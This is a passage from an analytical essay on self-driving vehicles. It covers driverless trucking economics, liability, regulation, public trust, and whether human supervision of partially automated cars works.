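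Freight companies have the opposite incentive, to remove the driver. Under American rules, a lorry driver may drive for 11 hours, with a half-hour break, and must then rest for 10, so a journey with 15 hours of driving takes one driver at least 25½ hours. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that Aurora's trucks cover the 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix in about 15 hours. But Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, which adds to the cost of the other miles.

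Liability gives carmakers another reason to keep a driver. A maker that tells the driver to watch the road can usually pass on at least part of the blame for a crash, as Tesla did in the *Benavides* case. It can hardly blame her if it has told her she may look away. The protection is expensive when it fails, as the punitive damages in that case show. A company that operates its own fleet has no driver to share the blame with, but it can insure a large number of similar vehicles based on their record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses how to price that insurance when the fleet moves somewhere its record may not apply.

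Regulation delays driverless vehicles in some places. California issued its first permits for testing autonomous heavy trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Britain does not expect its full regulatory system to be in place until 2027. But rules cannot be the main explanation for private cars, because Germany, Nevada and California allowed Level 3 cars and few people bought them.

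Companies also restrain one another. After Aurora's first driverless runs in 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora said that the request had nothing to do with safety or technical problems and that the observer did not supervise the driving. An observer who has no role in the driving adds no control under either definition. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* describes a bank's analysis, which found that in July 2026 neither Paccar nor Volvo had fully approved operation without an observer. Aurora built its second generation on trucks from another maker, International.

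Drivers' preferences are harder to measure. In a survey in early 2025 by the American motoring organisation AAA, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61% were afraid to ride in one. Most of them had presumably never ridden in one. But Compton notes that tens of thousands of people signed up in advance for Waymo's service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The survey and the sign-ups need not conflict, since a person may enjoy driving her own car and still take a driverless taxi home from a bar.

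### What supervised fleets teach

Some companies also treat supervised driving as a route to driverless driving. Tesla collects data from cars that its customers buy and supervise without pay, and each time a driver takes over, the company may learn about a situation its software handles badly. A million cars that each drive 30 miles a day cover 30 million miles daily, enough to encounter a once-in-10-million-mile event about three times. Waymo's fleet would take more than two weeks to encounter one.

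Supervised driving is a good way to find rare events but a poor way to measure safety. When a driver brakes, nobody sees what the car would have done. Engineers can reconstruct the rest in simulation, as Kalra and Paddock describe developers doing, but the result is only as good as their model of how other road users would have reacted. A billion supervised miles without a death would show that drivers and cars together can avoid harm, but would count for very little towards the 275 million miles that the car has to drive alone.

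Companies can also collect the data with paid test drivers, as Waymo did in its early years. The need for data therefore explains why a company might begin with customers, but not why makers with no plans for a driverless car still sell supervised ones.

### The case for skipping partial automation

Some developers concluded long ago that relying on a driver to supervise the car was a mistake. In 2013 Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, after telling them to watch the road. Cameras recorded people using their phones and putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. Google dropped the motorway product and worked on cars that needed no driver, a project that became Waymo. Ford said in 2017 that it would skip Level 3, after its engineers had dozed off in test cars. Zoox, which Amazon owns, built a taxi without a steering wheel and opened it to the public in Las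 Vegas in 2025.

Critics of partial automation argue that human supervision gets worse as the machine improves. A driver stays alert if she has to correct her car every few minutes, but not if she has to correct it only twice a year. The takeover experiments, the Tempe crash and American insurance data support this. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation found little evidence that partial automation, unlike automatic emergency braking, prevented crashes, and described it as a convenience feature. Waymo adds that emergency braking halves only one type of crash, which accounts for about a quarter of the total. That removes about an eighth of all crashes, far less than the reduction Waymo reports for its own cars.

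Anyone who accepts this argument still has to say what people should drive in the meantime. In 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company it had funded with Volkswagen, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off, and turned to the kinds of assistance it had planned to skip. Someone in a village that no driverless taxi serves can only choose between a car with assistance and one without, so the useful comparison for her is between designs, such as a guardian and a system that drives while she watches.

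The claim that people supervise badly is also narrower than it sounds. Neogi and colleagues note that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, whose 1951 report is usually cited for it, called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. Some failures of attention may therefore come from the tasks and displays that designers give people. Supervisors who regularly have to do something, such as choose when to change lanes, might stay more alert than those who only have to watch the road. This is plausible, but judging by Google's employees and the drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments, the tasks and displays would have to change a great deal.

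Cars without a driver still need some human supervision. The remote assistant in Michigan who misjudged the school bus was responding on a screen to a request from a car that usually drives without help. That car was stationary and the assistant had time to look, while the operator in Tempe had a moving car and no such time. Remote assistance therefore gives people the decisions that can wait and leaves the urgent ones to the car, whereas a semi-autonomous car often does the reverse.
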